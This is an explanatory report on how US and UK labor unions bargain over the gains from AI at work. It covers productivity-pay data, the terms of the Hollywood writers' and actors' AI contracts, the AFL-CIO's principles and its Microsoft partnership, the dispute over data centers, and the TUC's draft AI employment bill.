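# Labor unions' positions on who should benefit from AI in the workplace

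## What the gains from AI are and how unions bargain over them

Labor unions in the United States and Britain argue that when artificial intelligence (AI) makes work more productive, workers should share the proceeds with the firm's owners. Unions made the same argument about earlier machines. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, has extended it to offices, newsrooms and film studios.

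Unions and employers bargain over how to divide a productivity gain, which is a rise in output per hour worked. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first unaided and then with AI. With AI they took 40% less time on average, and the quality of the work rose by 18%. At that speed, a worker can do about two-thirds more in an hour. The gain could go to workers as higher pay or shorter hours, to the firm as profit, or to customers as lower prices, and some workers could lose their jobs.

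### Unions, agreements and bargaining power

A labor union (in Britain, a trade union) is an organization through which workers deal jointly with their employer. Its main tool is the collective agreement, a binding contract between a union and one or more employers that sets pay and conditions for the workers it covers. In Britain, the terms usually bind through each worker's own employment contract. A US agreement covers everyone in the jobs the union bargains for, members or not, so agreements cover slightly more workers than belong to unions. A union federation, such as the AFL-CIO in the United States or the TUC in Britain, is made up of many unions. It lobbies and coordinates but seldom bargains over pay itself.

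A worker who bargains alone can only threaten to quit, which rarely hurts a large employer. A union can threaten a strike, in which workers all stop work at once. The strength of that threat depends on how much the lost output would cost the firm, how easily it can replace the strikers, and how long they can go without pay.

In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, the American economist Dean Baker (2026) blames the law for most of the decline of US unions. He points to the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which let states ban contracts that require every worker a union represents to pay toward its costs. He adds that companies face trivial penalties for firing organizers, and that many stall until a new union gives up on a first contract. Canada, which has a similar economy but different labor laws, has not had a comparable decline.

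Unions represented 11.2% of US wage and salary workers in 2025, and 10.0%, or 14.7 million people, were union members, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). The survey missed October because of the federal shutdown, so small changes from 2024 mean little. The membership rate was 32.9% in the public sector and 5.9% in the private sector. The private-sector rate was 16.5% in 1983, according to the Center for Economic and Policy Research's *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025*.

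In the United Kingdom, employers report wider coverage by collective agreements than employees do. The Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026) puts union membership at 22.4% of employees. Employers reported that a collective agreement helped set the pay for 39.9% of jobs (89.6% in the public sector and 19.5% in the private sector). But in a separate household survey, only 26.1% of employees said that an agreement between their employer and a union affected their pay and conditions. Some employees may not know how their employer sets their pay. The employers' question is also broader because it includes agreements with workers' committees as well as unions, according to the department's technical notes. The true figure for union agreements probably lies between the two.

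Union coverage is lowest in the industries where office AI has the most uses. In the US, 0.8% of workers in finance belong to a union, 1.2% in insurance, and 1.3% in professional and technical services. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) calls this the "Great Mismatch", a phrase from three Brookings Institution researchers. Most workers in these industries have no union contract to renegotiate, even if unions win gains for their own members.

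### A firm with 100 workers

Suppose a firm employs 100 people for 40 hours a week and pays each $1,200 a week, about the US median for full-time work. Each worker makes one unit an hour, so the firm makes 4,000 units a week, which it sells for $40 each. Weekly sales are $160,000 and payroll is $120,000, which leaves $40,000 for the owners.

AI then raises output per hour by 25%. The old output now needs 4,000 ÷ 1.25 = 3,200 hours, which is 80 people working 40 hours or 100 people working 32. Alternatively, all 100 can keep working 40 hours and make 5,000 units. The last column of the table gives the labor share, the part of the firm's income that goes to workers.

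| What the firm does | Weekly sales | Weekly pay per worker | Payroll | Left for owners | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4,000 at $40 | $1,200 | $120,000 | $40,000 | 75% |
| Cuts 20 jobs | 4,000 at $40 | $1,200 | $96,000 | $64,000 | 60% |
| Moves everyone to 32 hours | 4,000 at $40 | $1,200 | $120,000 | $40,000 | 75% |
| Sells more, keeps the extra as profit | 5,000 at $40 | $1,200 | $120,000 | $80,000 | 60% |
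| Sells more, puts all the extra into wages | 5,000 at $40 | $1,600 | $160,000 | $40,000 | 80% |
| Sells more, raises pay and profit by 25% each | 5,000 at $40 | $1,500 | $150,000 | $50,000 | 75% |
| Sells more by cutting the price | 5,000 at $32 | $1,200 | $120,000 | $40,000 | 75% |

With a 32-hour week, hourly pay rises from $30 to $37.50, so weekly pay stays the same and the workers take the whole gain as time off. If the firm cuts prices instead, neither the workers nor the owners gain, and customers get 1,000 more units for the same money.

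The example assumes that the firm has no costs but wages, that AI helps every worker equally, that people work at the same pace in a shorter week, and that buyers will take another 1,000 units at the old price. It also treats the AI as free. If the AI costs $8,000 a week, cutting 20 jobs adds $16,000 to the owners' income instead of $24,000, and the 32-hour week leaves them $8,000 worse off than before. A 33.6-hour week would produce just enough extra output to cover that cost. If the AI costs $24,000 a week, the supplier, with which the firm's union has no agreement, collects everything the job cuts save.

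A 25% jump is also large for a whole economy. Output per hour in US business outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. At that pace, a 25% rise would take almost eleven years.

A union also has more bargaining power before a firm installs AI than after. Before the firm installs it, a strike by 20 of the 100 workers stops a fifth of production. Afterward, the other 80 can produce the original 4,000 units without them.

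### Why unions expect owners to take most of the gain

Unless a contract or a law provides otherwise, the employer chooses which row of the table applies. Unions expect the employer to choose one that favors the owners, and they often point to the history of US pay. The Economic Policy Institute, the think tank most associated with that history, has close ties to organized labor. It compares output per hour with typical pay, measured as the average pay and benefits of production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up roughly 80% of the private-sector workforce. In the quarterly index in *The widening productivity-pay gap*, productivity rose by about 96% between the end of 1979 and the third quarter of 2026, and typical pay rose by about 33%, both after inflation. Typical pay did not exceed its late-1979 level again until the end of 1997, by which time productivity had grown 22%.

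The American Federation of Teachers calculates in *Wages, Inequality, and the Roots of America's Affordability Crisis* that if typical pay had kept up with productivity since 1979, it would be 43% higher, or almost $23,000 more a year for a full-time worker earning the median wage.

According to the Roosevelt Institute's summary of research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, most of the gain from automation goes to the owners of capital even when productivity rises, and displaced workers often suffer long-term wage losses. Their 2018 paper *The Race between Man and Machine* treats production as a collection of tasks. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines, which lowers labor's share of income and can lower wages even while output grows. New tasks that people do better than machines tend to raise both. Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, cites the same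 paper as evidence that big technological advances create jobs. The theory gives unions reason to worry, but how workers fare depends largely on how fast new tasks appear.

### The dispute over pay and prices

The size of the gap between productivity and pay depends on how one measures pay and inflation, as critics of the comparison point out. The Economic Policy Institute says it chose its measures in *The Productivity–Pay Gap* to show how far a typical worker's living standard has kept up with what the economy could provide. It therefore leaves out highly paid managers, adjusts pay for consumer prices, and subtracts the wear on buildings and machines from output. Someone with a different question could reasonably choose other measures. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at the Brookings Institution, compared several measures of recent US pay with their own longer trends. Using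 a broader index of consumer prices, it found that every measure except the one that holds the mix of jobs constant has been at or above trend since 2023.

Official figures show how much the choice of price index matters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) covers the pay of everyone in the business sector, including executives. Between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026, output per hour in the sector rose 20.2%. Average hourly pay and benefits rose 9.5% when adjusted for consumer prices, and about 12.6% when adjusted for the prices of what businesses sell. Using business prices instead of consumer prices closes about three of the nearly eleven percentage points between pay growth and productivity growth.

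No further change of price index can remove that remainder, because it is the fall in the labor share under another name:

labor share = (hourly pay × hours) ÷ (price × output) = (hourly pay ÷ price) ÷ (output ÷ hours)

The last expression is pay, adjusted for the firm's own prices, divided by productivity, or output per hour. When average pay on that measure grows more slowly than productivity, the labor share falls. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8%, the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that it had held roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. The figure is partly an estimate, because the Bureau has to work out how much of a self-employed person's income counts as pay, which it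 does by assuming the same hourly rate as for employees.

The labor share also helps show how much of the missing pay went to owners, which union arguments tend to blur. If the labor share were 60% to 65%, average US pay would now be some 14% to 23% higher. Typical pay would have to be about 47% higher to have kept up with productivity since 1979, according to the Economic Policy Institute's index. The comparison is rough because the two series cover different parts of the economy, but it suggests that owners' larger share accounts for perhaps a third to a half of the gap. Much of the rest went to other employees. The Economic Policy Institute and the American Federation of Teachers both say that the missing pay went to the salaries of highly paid corporate and professional staff as well as to profits.

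AI has caused little of this so far. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). The record-low labor share is evidence that most workers are in a weak position to bargain in the economy AI is entering.

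The critics also reply that competition will lower prices. If rival firms can all buy the same AI, one will cut its price to win customers and the others will have to follow, which passes the gain to consumers, most of whom are also workers. Roytburg gives the 1990s as a precedent. A few companies took the early profits, but cheaper software then spread productivity growth through the economy, and wages then rose. She cautions that AI may not follow the same timetable. Barr agrees that competition makes it more likely that both consumers and workers benefit, though he says it would not reduce inequality by itself. He also describes a future in which a handful of AI companies dominate the market and most of the returns go to their owners. Even where prices fall, each buyer gains only a little, far less than a household loses when a job is cut. A union that represents the 20 redundant workers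 in the example therefore has little reason to accept cheaper goods as compensation.

### The postwar precedent

Baker thinks the problem is more familiar than most commentators on AI suppose. From 1947 to 1973, US productivity grew by roughly 3.0% a year, well above the recent rate, which raised living standards for most people without causing mass unemployment. He gives unions most of the credit. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to one in the 1950s and 1960s, and unions made sure that higher output meant higher pay and benefits.

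The pay data broadly fit Baker's account. On the Economic Policy Institute's index, productivity rose 115% between early 1948 and early 1973 and typical pay rose 94%, so workers got most of the gain. Whether unions were the main cause is harder to establish. Baker notes that the federal minimum wage rose roughly in step with productivity until 1968, when unemployment was under 4%. The rising minimum wage and low unemployment would each have lifted pay even without unions. His comparison with Canada bears on why US unions shrank, but he doesn't ask whether typical pay kept up with productivity any better in Canada, where unions shrank much less. That would be a better test of whether unions raised pay.

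Baker also doubts that AI will bring a boom, and says that even 3.0% a year over the next decade would be very impressive. Growth in the latest year was 2.1%, which is better than the 1.5% a year of 2007 to 2019 but only equal to the average since 1947, so it is not a boom. This does not rule out a boom, because national figures will change only once many firms have reorganized their work around AI. Baker's case for unions does not depend on the forecast, because workers without bargaining power will get little of even a small gain and will miss out on more if the gain is large.

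Unions bargain over the gains from AI in three main ways. One is to negotiate contracts that require employers to get consent and pay before using AI in certain ways; the Hollywood agreements of 2023 and 2026 are the best-known examples. Another is to win a say in how employers introduce AI, which is the main concern of the AFL-CIO and the TUC. The most direct is to claim a share of the gains through higher pay, a shorter working week, a share of profits or a levy.

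## What Hollywood's writers and actors won on AI

Hollywood's unions negotiate a price for each script, day of acting and rerun, so their AI terms deal mainly with what a studio owes when software does part of the job. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers, and SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers. Both bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services. Both unions went on strike in 2023 and reached four-year agreements in 2026 without a strike.

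### The writers' strike and Article 72

In 2023 the writers demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use AI text as source material, and that no one train AI on scripts the contract covers, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The studios would not negotiate on AI when the strike began, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The strike lasted 148 days, and writers could go back to work on September 27, 2023, the law firm DLA Piper (2023) reported.

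The writers won much of their first two demands. The WGA (2023) memorandum of agreement added Article 72 on generative AI, under which only a person can be a writer. AI-generated text is therefore not "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and stories that writers produce. A studio that gives a writer AI-generated text to work from must disclose that it came from AI. The studio cannot treat the text as an earlier draft when setting the writer's pay, or as source material when deciding the writer's credit.

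Credited writers receive residuals, which are payments for reuse. For a cinema film, these include 1.2% of the distributor's receipts from television and streaming, according to the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026). AI text also cannot disqualify a writer from "separated rights", a group of rights in original work that includes payments for sequels.

A studio cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script, though it can require the use of a program that checks for plagiarism. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent, and the result then counts as the writer's own work.

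In its summary of the 2023 contract, the WGA tells members that AI can't write or rewrite literary material. This is true mostly by definition, since nothing AI writes counts as literary material. Article 72 sets what a studio owes a writer it hires to work on an AI-generated script, but doesn't stop the studio from generating one. The contract's separate minimum staffing rules give television writers some job protection. A series of 7 to 12 episodes needs at least five writers in its writers' room, unless one person writes every episode.

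### A writer handed an AI script

In Article 72's worked example, a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay, with no other material, and asks for a rewrite. The studio must pay the writer as the first writer of a screenplay, plus the extra sum due when a writer starts without assigned material. The AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) give the minimums, the lowest fees the contract allows. For a film that costs $5 million or more, they are as follows until May 1, 2027.

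| Job | Minimum fee |
|---|---|
| First writer, no assigned material | $103,822 + $23,077 = $126,899 |
| Page-one rewrite of a human writer's script | $57,500 |
| Ordinary rewrite of a human writer's script | $46,152 |

The writer gets about 2.75 times the ordinary rewrite fee, a difference of $80,747. Studios can't pay less for work on an AI script by using the page-one rate, which is new in 2026 and covers replacing all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. On a lower-budget film, the first writer gets at least $61,990, compared with $30,273 for a rewrite.

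If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the first writer's script, the second writer's minimum fee is $46,152. The studio owes the two writers at least $173,051 in total, whether or not the first writer started from an AI draft. If the draft helps the first writer finish sooner, that writer earns the same money in less time.

Writers on weekly pay have no such protection. The minimum for a film writer is $7,511 a week, so a studio that needs a writer for six weeks instead of ten saves $30,044. Article 72 also protects only the minimum, so writers who usually earn more have to negotiate the difference themselves.

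### Why the 2023 contract left training open

The writers did not win their third demand, a ban on training AI with their scripts. In Article 72, the two sides agreed that the law was uncertain and changing quickly, and each reserved its rights. Studios usually own the copyright in scripts they commission, but some writers keep certain rights in their work. The contract leaves those writers, and the guild on their behalf, free to argue that training falls within those rights.

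The guild has since campaigned on AI outside its contract. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a December 2024 letter urging the heads of seven studios and streaming companies to stop what the guild calls AI theft of writers' work. It also lists bills the guild supports that would make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. In October 2026 the guild joined SAG-AFTRA and other unions in a court brief supporting *The New York Times* against Microsoft and OpenAI. The unions told the court that developers had used their members' scripts, programs and music without consent.

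The guild argues that such training isn't fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. It filed a brief taking the same position in a case against Ross Intelligence, which had copied case summaries to train a legal search tool. In September 2026 the Third Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that Ross's copying was not fair use, but it distinguished the search tool from generative AI. Whether training generative AI is fair use, the question that matters most to writers, is still open.

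### What the 2026 contract added on training

The WGA (2026) memorandum of agreement keeps the 2023 terms and adds a paragraph, G.2, on licensing scripts as training data. A studio must notify the guild in writing if it receives compensation for licensing scripts to a company outside its corporate group. This applies only when the license is for training a generative AI system that is commercially available to the public, so that the system can create new outputs. The requirement therefore leaves out uses that writers might care about, such as training by the studio's own affiliates or training of systems that aren't available to the public.

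| What happens to the scripts | Must the studio notify the guild under G.2? |
|---|---|
| An outside AI company pays to train a public chatbot on them | Yes |
| The studio trains its own model on them | No |
| The studio licenses them to its parent or a sister company | No |
| The studio licenses them for nothing | No |
| An outside company pays to train a private tool for studio staff | No |
| An AI company copies them without a license | No |

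The exception for sister companies matters because Amazon and Apple both run streaming services and develop AI. The guild can still ask about a studio's own use of AI at the twice-yearly meetings the 2023 contract provides for, and it keeps its rights under federal labor law to request information.

Even when G.2 applies, the studio doesn't have to pay the writers or change the license. If the guild asks, the studio has to meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any", under a confidentiality agreement. G.2 also sets no deadline for notifying the guild, so the guild may learn of a license only after the studio has agreed on the price and signed.

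In its summary of the 2026 deal, the WGA says the new requirements cover both scripts and the films and programs that studios make from them, but paragraph G.2 mentions only literary material. If a studio licensed finished episodes but no scripts, the two sides could disagree about whether it owed the writers any notice.

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios have always been reluctant to accept contract language on technology without an established record of use. That is a general explanation for refusing guaranteed payments, but it applies less well to training than to artificial actors, since AI companies have plainly trained on scripts already. The guild also describes its health fund as a key focus of the 2026 talks, in which it won a projected $280 million in new company contributions over four years.

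The guild's AI page, updated on November 13, 2026, mentions no notice under G.2 and no arbitration over Article 72. The guild might not publicize a notice, because the talks that follow are confidential.

### Consent and pay for actors' replicas

SAG-AFTRA (2023) issued its strike order on July 13, 2023, and suspended it on November 9. Actors faced a more direct threat than writers did because a studio could scan an actor once and then generate new scenes with a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness. The 2023 contract set consent and pay rules that depend on where the replica comes from, and the 2026 contract tightened them.

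An "employment-based" replica is one that a studio makes of an actor it has hired for a film. The studio needs the actor's consent to create it and must give the actor a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica in new scenes. It then pays the actor for the days they would have needed to perform those scenes in person. Using the replica in another film requires new consent and separate bargaining.

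If an actor earns $1,500 a day and the studio uses a replica for scenes that would have taken three days, the actor receives $4,500, the same as for performing them. If three days of filming would have cost $300,000 besides the actor's pay, and generating the scenes costs $100,000, the studio saves $200,000. The actor gets three free days but no share of the $200,000, some of which is pay that the crew would have earned. The actor's payment depends on the studio's good-faith estimate of how long the scenes would have taken.

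An "independently created" replica is one the studio did not make itself, such as a replica the actor already had. The 2023 contract required consent and contributions to the union's benefit funds, but left the actor's fee to bargaining. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the 2026 deal requires a fee of at least the minimum day rate and also gives the actor residuals if the same performance in person would have earned them.

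Studios also need consent for replicas of background actors, who fill out crowds and street scenes. If a studio uses one of these replicas in a speaking or other principal role, it owes the actor a principal performer's minimum pay. Studios can't use background replicas to avoid hiring the number of background actors the contract requires.

In 2023 studios kept the right to alter a performance digitally without new consent, as long as the result stayed close to what the actor had performed or what was in the script. A studio might have relied on a script the actor had never seen. The 2026 deal prevents this by counting only a script the actor received by the last day of performing the scene. For films that start shooting from July 2027, studios will also need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub them into another language. During a strike, studios can't use a replica if the actor could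 have refused both to consent to it and to do the work.

### The 2023 vote and its critics

The 2023 contract set much looser rules for synthetic performers. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that is not a copy of any particular actor, so the studio has no one to ask for consent. The studio only had to notify the union and bargain over what it would pay.

In a booklet, SAG-AFTRA (2023) urged members to approve the contract, which also raised most minimum pay by 7% immediately. Voting closed on December 5, 2023, with about 78% in favor on a turnout of about 38%. Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union on AI, argued that including any provision for synthetic performers gave studios permission to replace actors. Other opponents said that a studio could refuse to hire actors who didn't consent to a replica, which would leave those who needed the work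 with little real choice.

The objection about consent is harder to answer. Consent most helps actors who can safely refuse, and most actors are easy to replace. The 2026 deal addresses this slightly by requiring a studio to have a business reason it can state when it asks to scan an actor, though the studio need not volunteer the reason. Bateman's objection is weaker as a case for voting no, because rejecting the contract would not have banned synthetic performers and, until the two sides reached another deal, would have removed the duty to notify the union.

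### The "Tilly tax" and what replaced it

Before the 2026 talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to propose a fee on synthetic performers. A studio that used one would pay into a fund what a union actor would have earned in the role. People in the industry called this the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood, a much-publicized AI-generated actress. If the role paid $20,000, the studio would owe $20,000 whether it hired a person or generated one. The tax would have protected actors' jobs mainly by preventing studios from saving on acting costs when they cut those jobs.

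Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider a tax on synthetic performers, because the studios' use of them was still hypothetical. But that meant the tax would have cost the studios nothing at first. Refusing it left them free to use synthetic performers untaxed if the technology became good enough.

The two sides agreed on a test instead. The studios state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. The comparison with a replica matters because the usual reasons for using a synthetic performer, such as a stunt too dangerous for a person, often justify a replica too, and using a replica means paying a real actor.

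The contract does not define "significant additional value". The union has a good argument that lower costs alone don't count, since the value must be to the film. A studio could reply that the savings paid for better scenes. The studio must first notify the union and bargain with it on a fixed schedule. If the two sides can't agree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, a private judge whom both accept, and seek damages that may exceed what an actor would have earned.

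Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, which is awkward for a production that has already booked stages and crew. He also argues that uncertainty about the outcome is a deterrent. Its strength depends on the odds and the damages. For the $20,000 role, a one-in-four chance of paying $100,000 has an expected cost of $25,000, more than the tax. At one in ten, the expected cost falls to $10,000, and the tax would have deterred more. Neither side can estimate the odds or the damages well until arbitrators have decided some cases.

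Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, sees an advantage in working out the rules on real projects as AI develops, and says the next contract could make them more concrete. That contract is not due until 2030, which is a long wait given how fast AI is changing. Screen Daily reported that members were more satisfied than in 2023 and that 91.4% of those voting approved the deal.

### What advertisers agreed to pay

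Advertisers had accepted fixed charges a year earlier, in a commercials contract that runs for three years from April 2025. Actors in commercials earn a session fee for the performance, use fees when the commercial runs, and holding fees that keep it available for later use. According to SAG-AFTRA's (2025) summary of the contract, the advertiser owes the actor at least 1.5 session fees for each commercial with a replica's performance, plus use and holding fees. It owes no extra session fee if the actor's existing session pay already covers the replaced work.

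A synthetic performer that appears alongside at least one human on camera also costs 1.5 session fees, plus use and holding fees where they apply. That money goes to the union's benefit funds. If a session fee is $1,000, the advertiser pays $1,500 for a replica or a synthetic performer and $1,000 for an actor in person, plus benefit contributions of up to 23.5% in each case. Under the full contract text (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), the advertiser can partly offset the charge for a replica by crediting one session fee against use fees.

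| | Film and television, 2026 | Commercials, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of a hired actor | Pay for the days the actor would have worked | At least 1.5 session fees, plus use and holding fees |
| Synthetic performer with a human on camera | Must add "significant additional value"; payment bargained | 1.5 session fees, plus use and holding fees, to benefit funds |
| Synthetic performer with no human on camera | Same test and bargaining | Payment to benefit funds, amount bargained |
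| Training AI on performances | Notice of certain paid licenses | Union's consent |

The commercials contract also bars advertisers from using synthetic performers "primarily or materially" to save money. An advertiser that breaks this rule owes the benefit funds what a human would have earned in the role. An arbitrator in a film case could award more, so a studio may face a heavier penalty, even though the amount it ordinarily owes is less certain.

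The actors' film contract has a notice rule on AI training much like the writers' G.2, while the commercials contract requires advertisers to get the union's consent before they train generative AI on work done under it. The largest gap in the commercials contract is advertisements with no human on camera, which replace the most actors and are the only case in which the advertiser owes no fixed amount.

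## How the AFL-CIO and the TUC seek a say in the use of AI

Hollywood's unions put their AI terms into contracts because they bargain directly with the studios. Federations such as the AFL-CIO and the TUC seldom bargain with employers, so they have tried to influence AI through a partnership with a developer, public campaigns and proposed laws. They mostly ask for a say in how employers use AI, for example through notice before an employer introduces it and human review of its decisions.

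### The Microsoft partnership

Microsoft and the AFL-CIO announced a partnership with three goals on December 11, 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft would teach union leaders and workers about AI, with sessions starting in early 2024 and workshops for particular occupations through 2026. It would also host "labor summits" where workers could give feedback to the people developing its AI products. The two organizations would lobby together for policies such as more apprenticeships and more funding for technical education.

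The announcement included a neutrality agreement, in which an employer promises not to oppose its workers' efforts to unionize. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) had already negotiated one for video game workers at Activision and ZeniMax, two companies Microsoft had bought. In the 2023 agreement, Microsoft offered neutrality to the AFL-CIO's other unions as well.

In its partnership with the AFL-CIO, Microsoft did not promise workers a share of its AI revenue, protection from layoffs, or changes to products they objected to. In Social Europe's *AFL-CIO/Microsoft AI partnership*, Philip Freeman of the European Trade Union Institute pointed out that the full terms were not public and did not seem to be legally binding. If Microsoft changed its attitude to unions, the AFL-CIO might have no remedy. He still thought the partnership was a significant step because it dealt with how AI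 would affect the quality of jobs as well as their number.

The neutrality agreements have had clearer results than the three goals. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the union at ZeniMax won a contract under which AI must support workers, not replace them. Management must also notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools. GeekWire reported in December 2023 that Microsoft had already made concessions on AI in the ZeniMax talks, so most of the credit belongs to the CWA's earlier agreement, not the AFL-CIO partnership. GeekWire also noted that unions had made little progress among Microsoft's own engineers and office staff. Microsoft announced about 15,000 job cuts in May and July 2025, and nothing in the partnership's published terms prevented them.

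### The AFL-CIO's eight principles

In October 2025 the AFL-CIO launched its "Workers First Initiative on AI", which it said would ensure that working people "reap the benefits" of the technology. Most of the demands in its *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025) concern protection from harm.

| Principle | Main demands | Benefit or protection |
|---|---|---|
| Labor rights and bargaining | Negotiation over new technology; notice, income support and retraining if jobs go | Mostly protection |
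| Limits on harmful uses at work | Consent to data collection; human review; a right to appeal | Protection |
| Copyright | No AI training on creative work without consent and payment | Both |
| Training | Apprenticeships and courses run jointly with unions | Benefit |
| Worker voice in research | A role for unions in publicly funded AI research | Both |
| Transparency and accountability | Clear explanations; a right to override AI; liability for harm | Protection |
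| Government purchasing | Negotiation with public-sector unions before agencies adopt AI | Protection |
| Civil rights and democracy | No discriminatory systems; penalties for misuse in elections | Protection |

The copyright principle is the only one of the AFL-CIO's eight that includes payment when AI uses something a worker made, and it mainly helps people in creative industries and sports. None of the eight includes a demand for higher pay, shorter hours or a share of profits when AI raises output. The AFL-CIO could reasonably answer that its member unions negotiate pay, and that the first principle would give them more opportunities to do so.

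The federation's convention in Minneapolis in June 2026 went slightly further. Its *Resolution 7* (2026) repeats the eight principles and demands "economic policies that allow workers to share in the economic gains that technology brings". It doesn't name those policies, but it is more specific about bargaining, demanding that public and private employers negotiate over both the development and the use of AI.

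Few US workers have a union that could conduct those negotiations. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief published with the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute on November 30, 2026, therefore recommends changing labor law, mainly by passing the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. The act would penalize employers that retaliate against organizers, provide for arbitration when an employer stalls over a first contract, and override state bans on compulsory union fees. Baker blames these three problems for the decline of US unions. The House of Representatives passed versions of the act in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not.

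### What the 2026 poll found

The AFL-CIO cites a poll it released in May 2026 to argue that the public supports its program. Hsu (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, describes the sample as 1,200 workers. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* instead reports 1,164 registered voters, including 364 union members whom the pollster added to enlarge the union sample. The reported margin of error, 2.9 percentage points, fits a sample of 1,164.

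Support for the protections was very high. Some 95% wanted to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on issues affecting individual workers' employment, and 85% wanted workers to have a say in how technology is designed. According to the AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, 94% said workers should know if AI is monitoring their work. Only 7% of those with jobs said their employer had disclosed how or when it used AI to monitor them, while 70% said it had not. The 70% may include people whose employers don't monitor them this way and so have nothing to disclose.

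The AFL-CIO also says that people "overwhelmingly" trust unions to protect workers from AI. People's World reports that 38% rated unions positively on the issue and 12% negatively. The 38% is well above the positive ratings for Democrats (17%), Republicans (10%) and employers (6%), but it is still a minority. The questions about protections also seem to have mentioned no drawbacks, such as higher prices or slower hiring, and most people will agree to a protection that appears to have none. None of the results the federation highlighted concerns who should get the money that AI saves.

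### Why unions disagree about data centers

Some union members are already earning a good deal from AI, because they build the data centers it runs on. Data centers provide at least half of the work hours at the electricians' union local around Washington, D.C., and at least 40% for building workers in central Ohio, union officials told Spotlight PA (2026). Other construction has been weak. Without data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June 2026 would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*

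North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and, in April, a labor agreement for a data-center campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Michigan. While critics often say construction jobs are temporary, Don Slaiman, political coordinator of the Washington electricians' local, told Hsu that his union has contracts running years ahead and that its members will also upgrade the equipment inside the data centers.

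Some hospitals use AI software to calculate how many hours of nursing each patient needs, which affects how many nurses they put on a shift. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, says the software misses things experienced nurses notice and puts patients in danger.

The two groups came into conflict in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed halting data-center construction until Congress passed protections against AI at work. About half a dozen union leaders appeared with him, but only the leaders of the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly supported a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby against a halt. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, also declined to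 back one. Her union runs a training program for teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The AFL-CIO's convention demanded that union members build AI data centers, that technology companies pay their share of energy and water costs, and that lawmakers regulate AI at work. Every affiliate could accept that list, though Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said it fell short. Mills Rodrigo argues that the federation is wasting an opportunity, since about seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centers in their area.

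Sanders's proposal would have given unions something to bargain with. AI companies urgently need data centers, so halting construction would hurt them far more than a critical resolution does. But construction workers would bear much of the harm from a halt, while the protections would mostly help nurses, office workers and others whose jobs AI threatens. Unless the unions representing those workers can offer the building trades something in return, the electricians have good reason to refuse to support a halt.

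### The TUC's draft law

The TUC has concentrated on legislation. In 2024 it published the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, a complete draft law by two employment lawyers, Allen and Masters. Most of the bill applies only to "high-risk decision-making", meaning decisions made or supported by AI that could have legal or similarly significant effects on workers or job applicants. Hiring, discipline and dismissal would normally qualify, even if a manager makes the final decision with help from the software.

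Before a call center, for example, starts using software that scores its agents' calls and recommends whom to dismiss, it must write a Workplace AI Risk Assessment. The assessment sets out what the system is for, how it reaches its results, what data it uses, and what risks it poses to health and safety, equality, privacy and human rights. The employer must share it with its staff and discuss their concerns.

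If the call center recognizes a union, it must also start consulting the union by February 1, "with a view to reaching agreement". If it doesn't, it must consult elected or appointed employee representatives instead. If the two sides don't agree, the call center can still go ahead. It must repeat the assessment and the consultation at least every 12 months and list the system in a register that workers can read.

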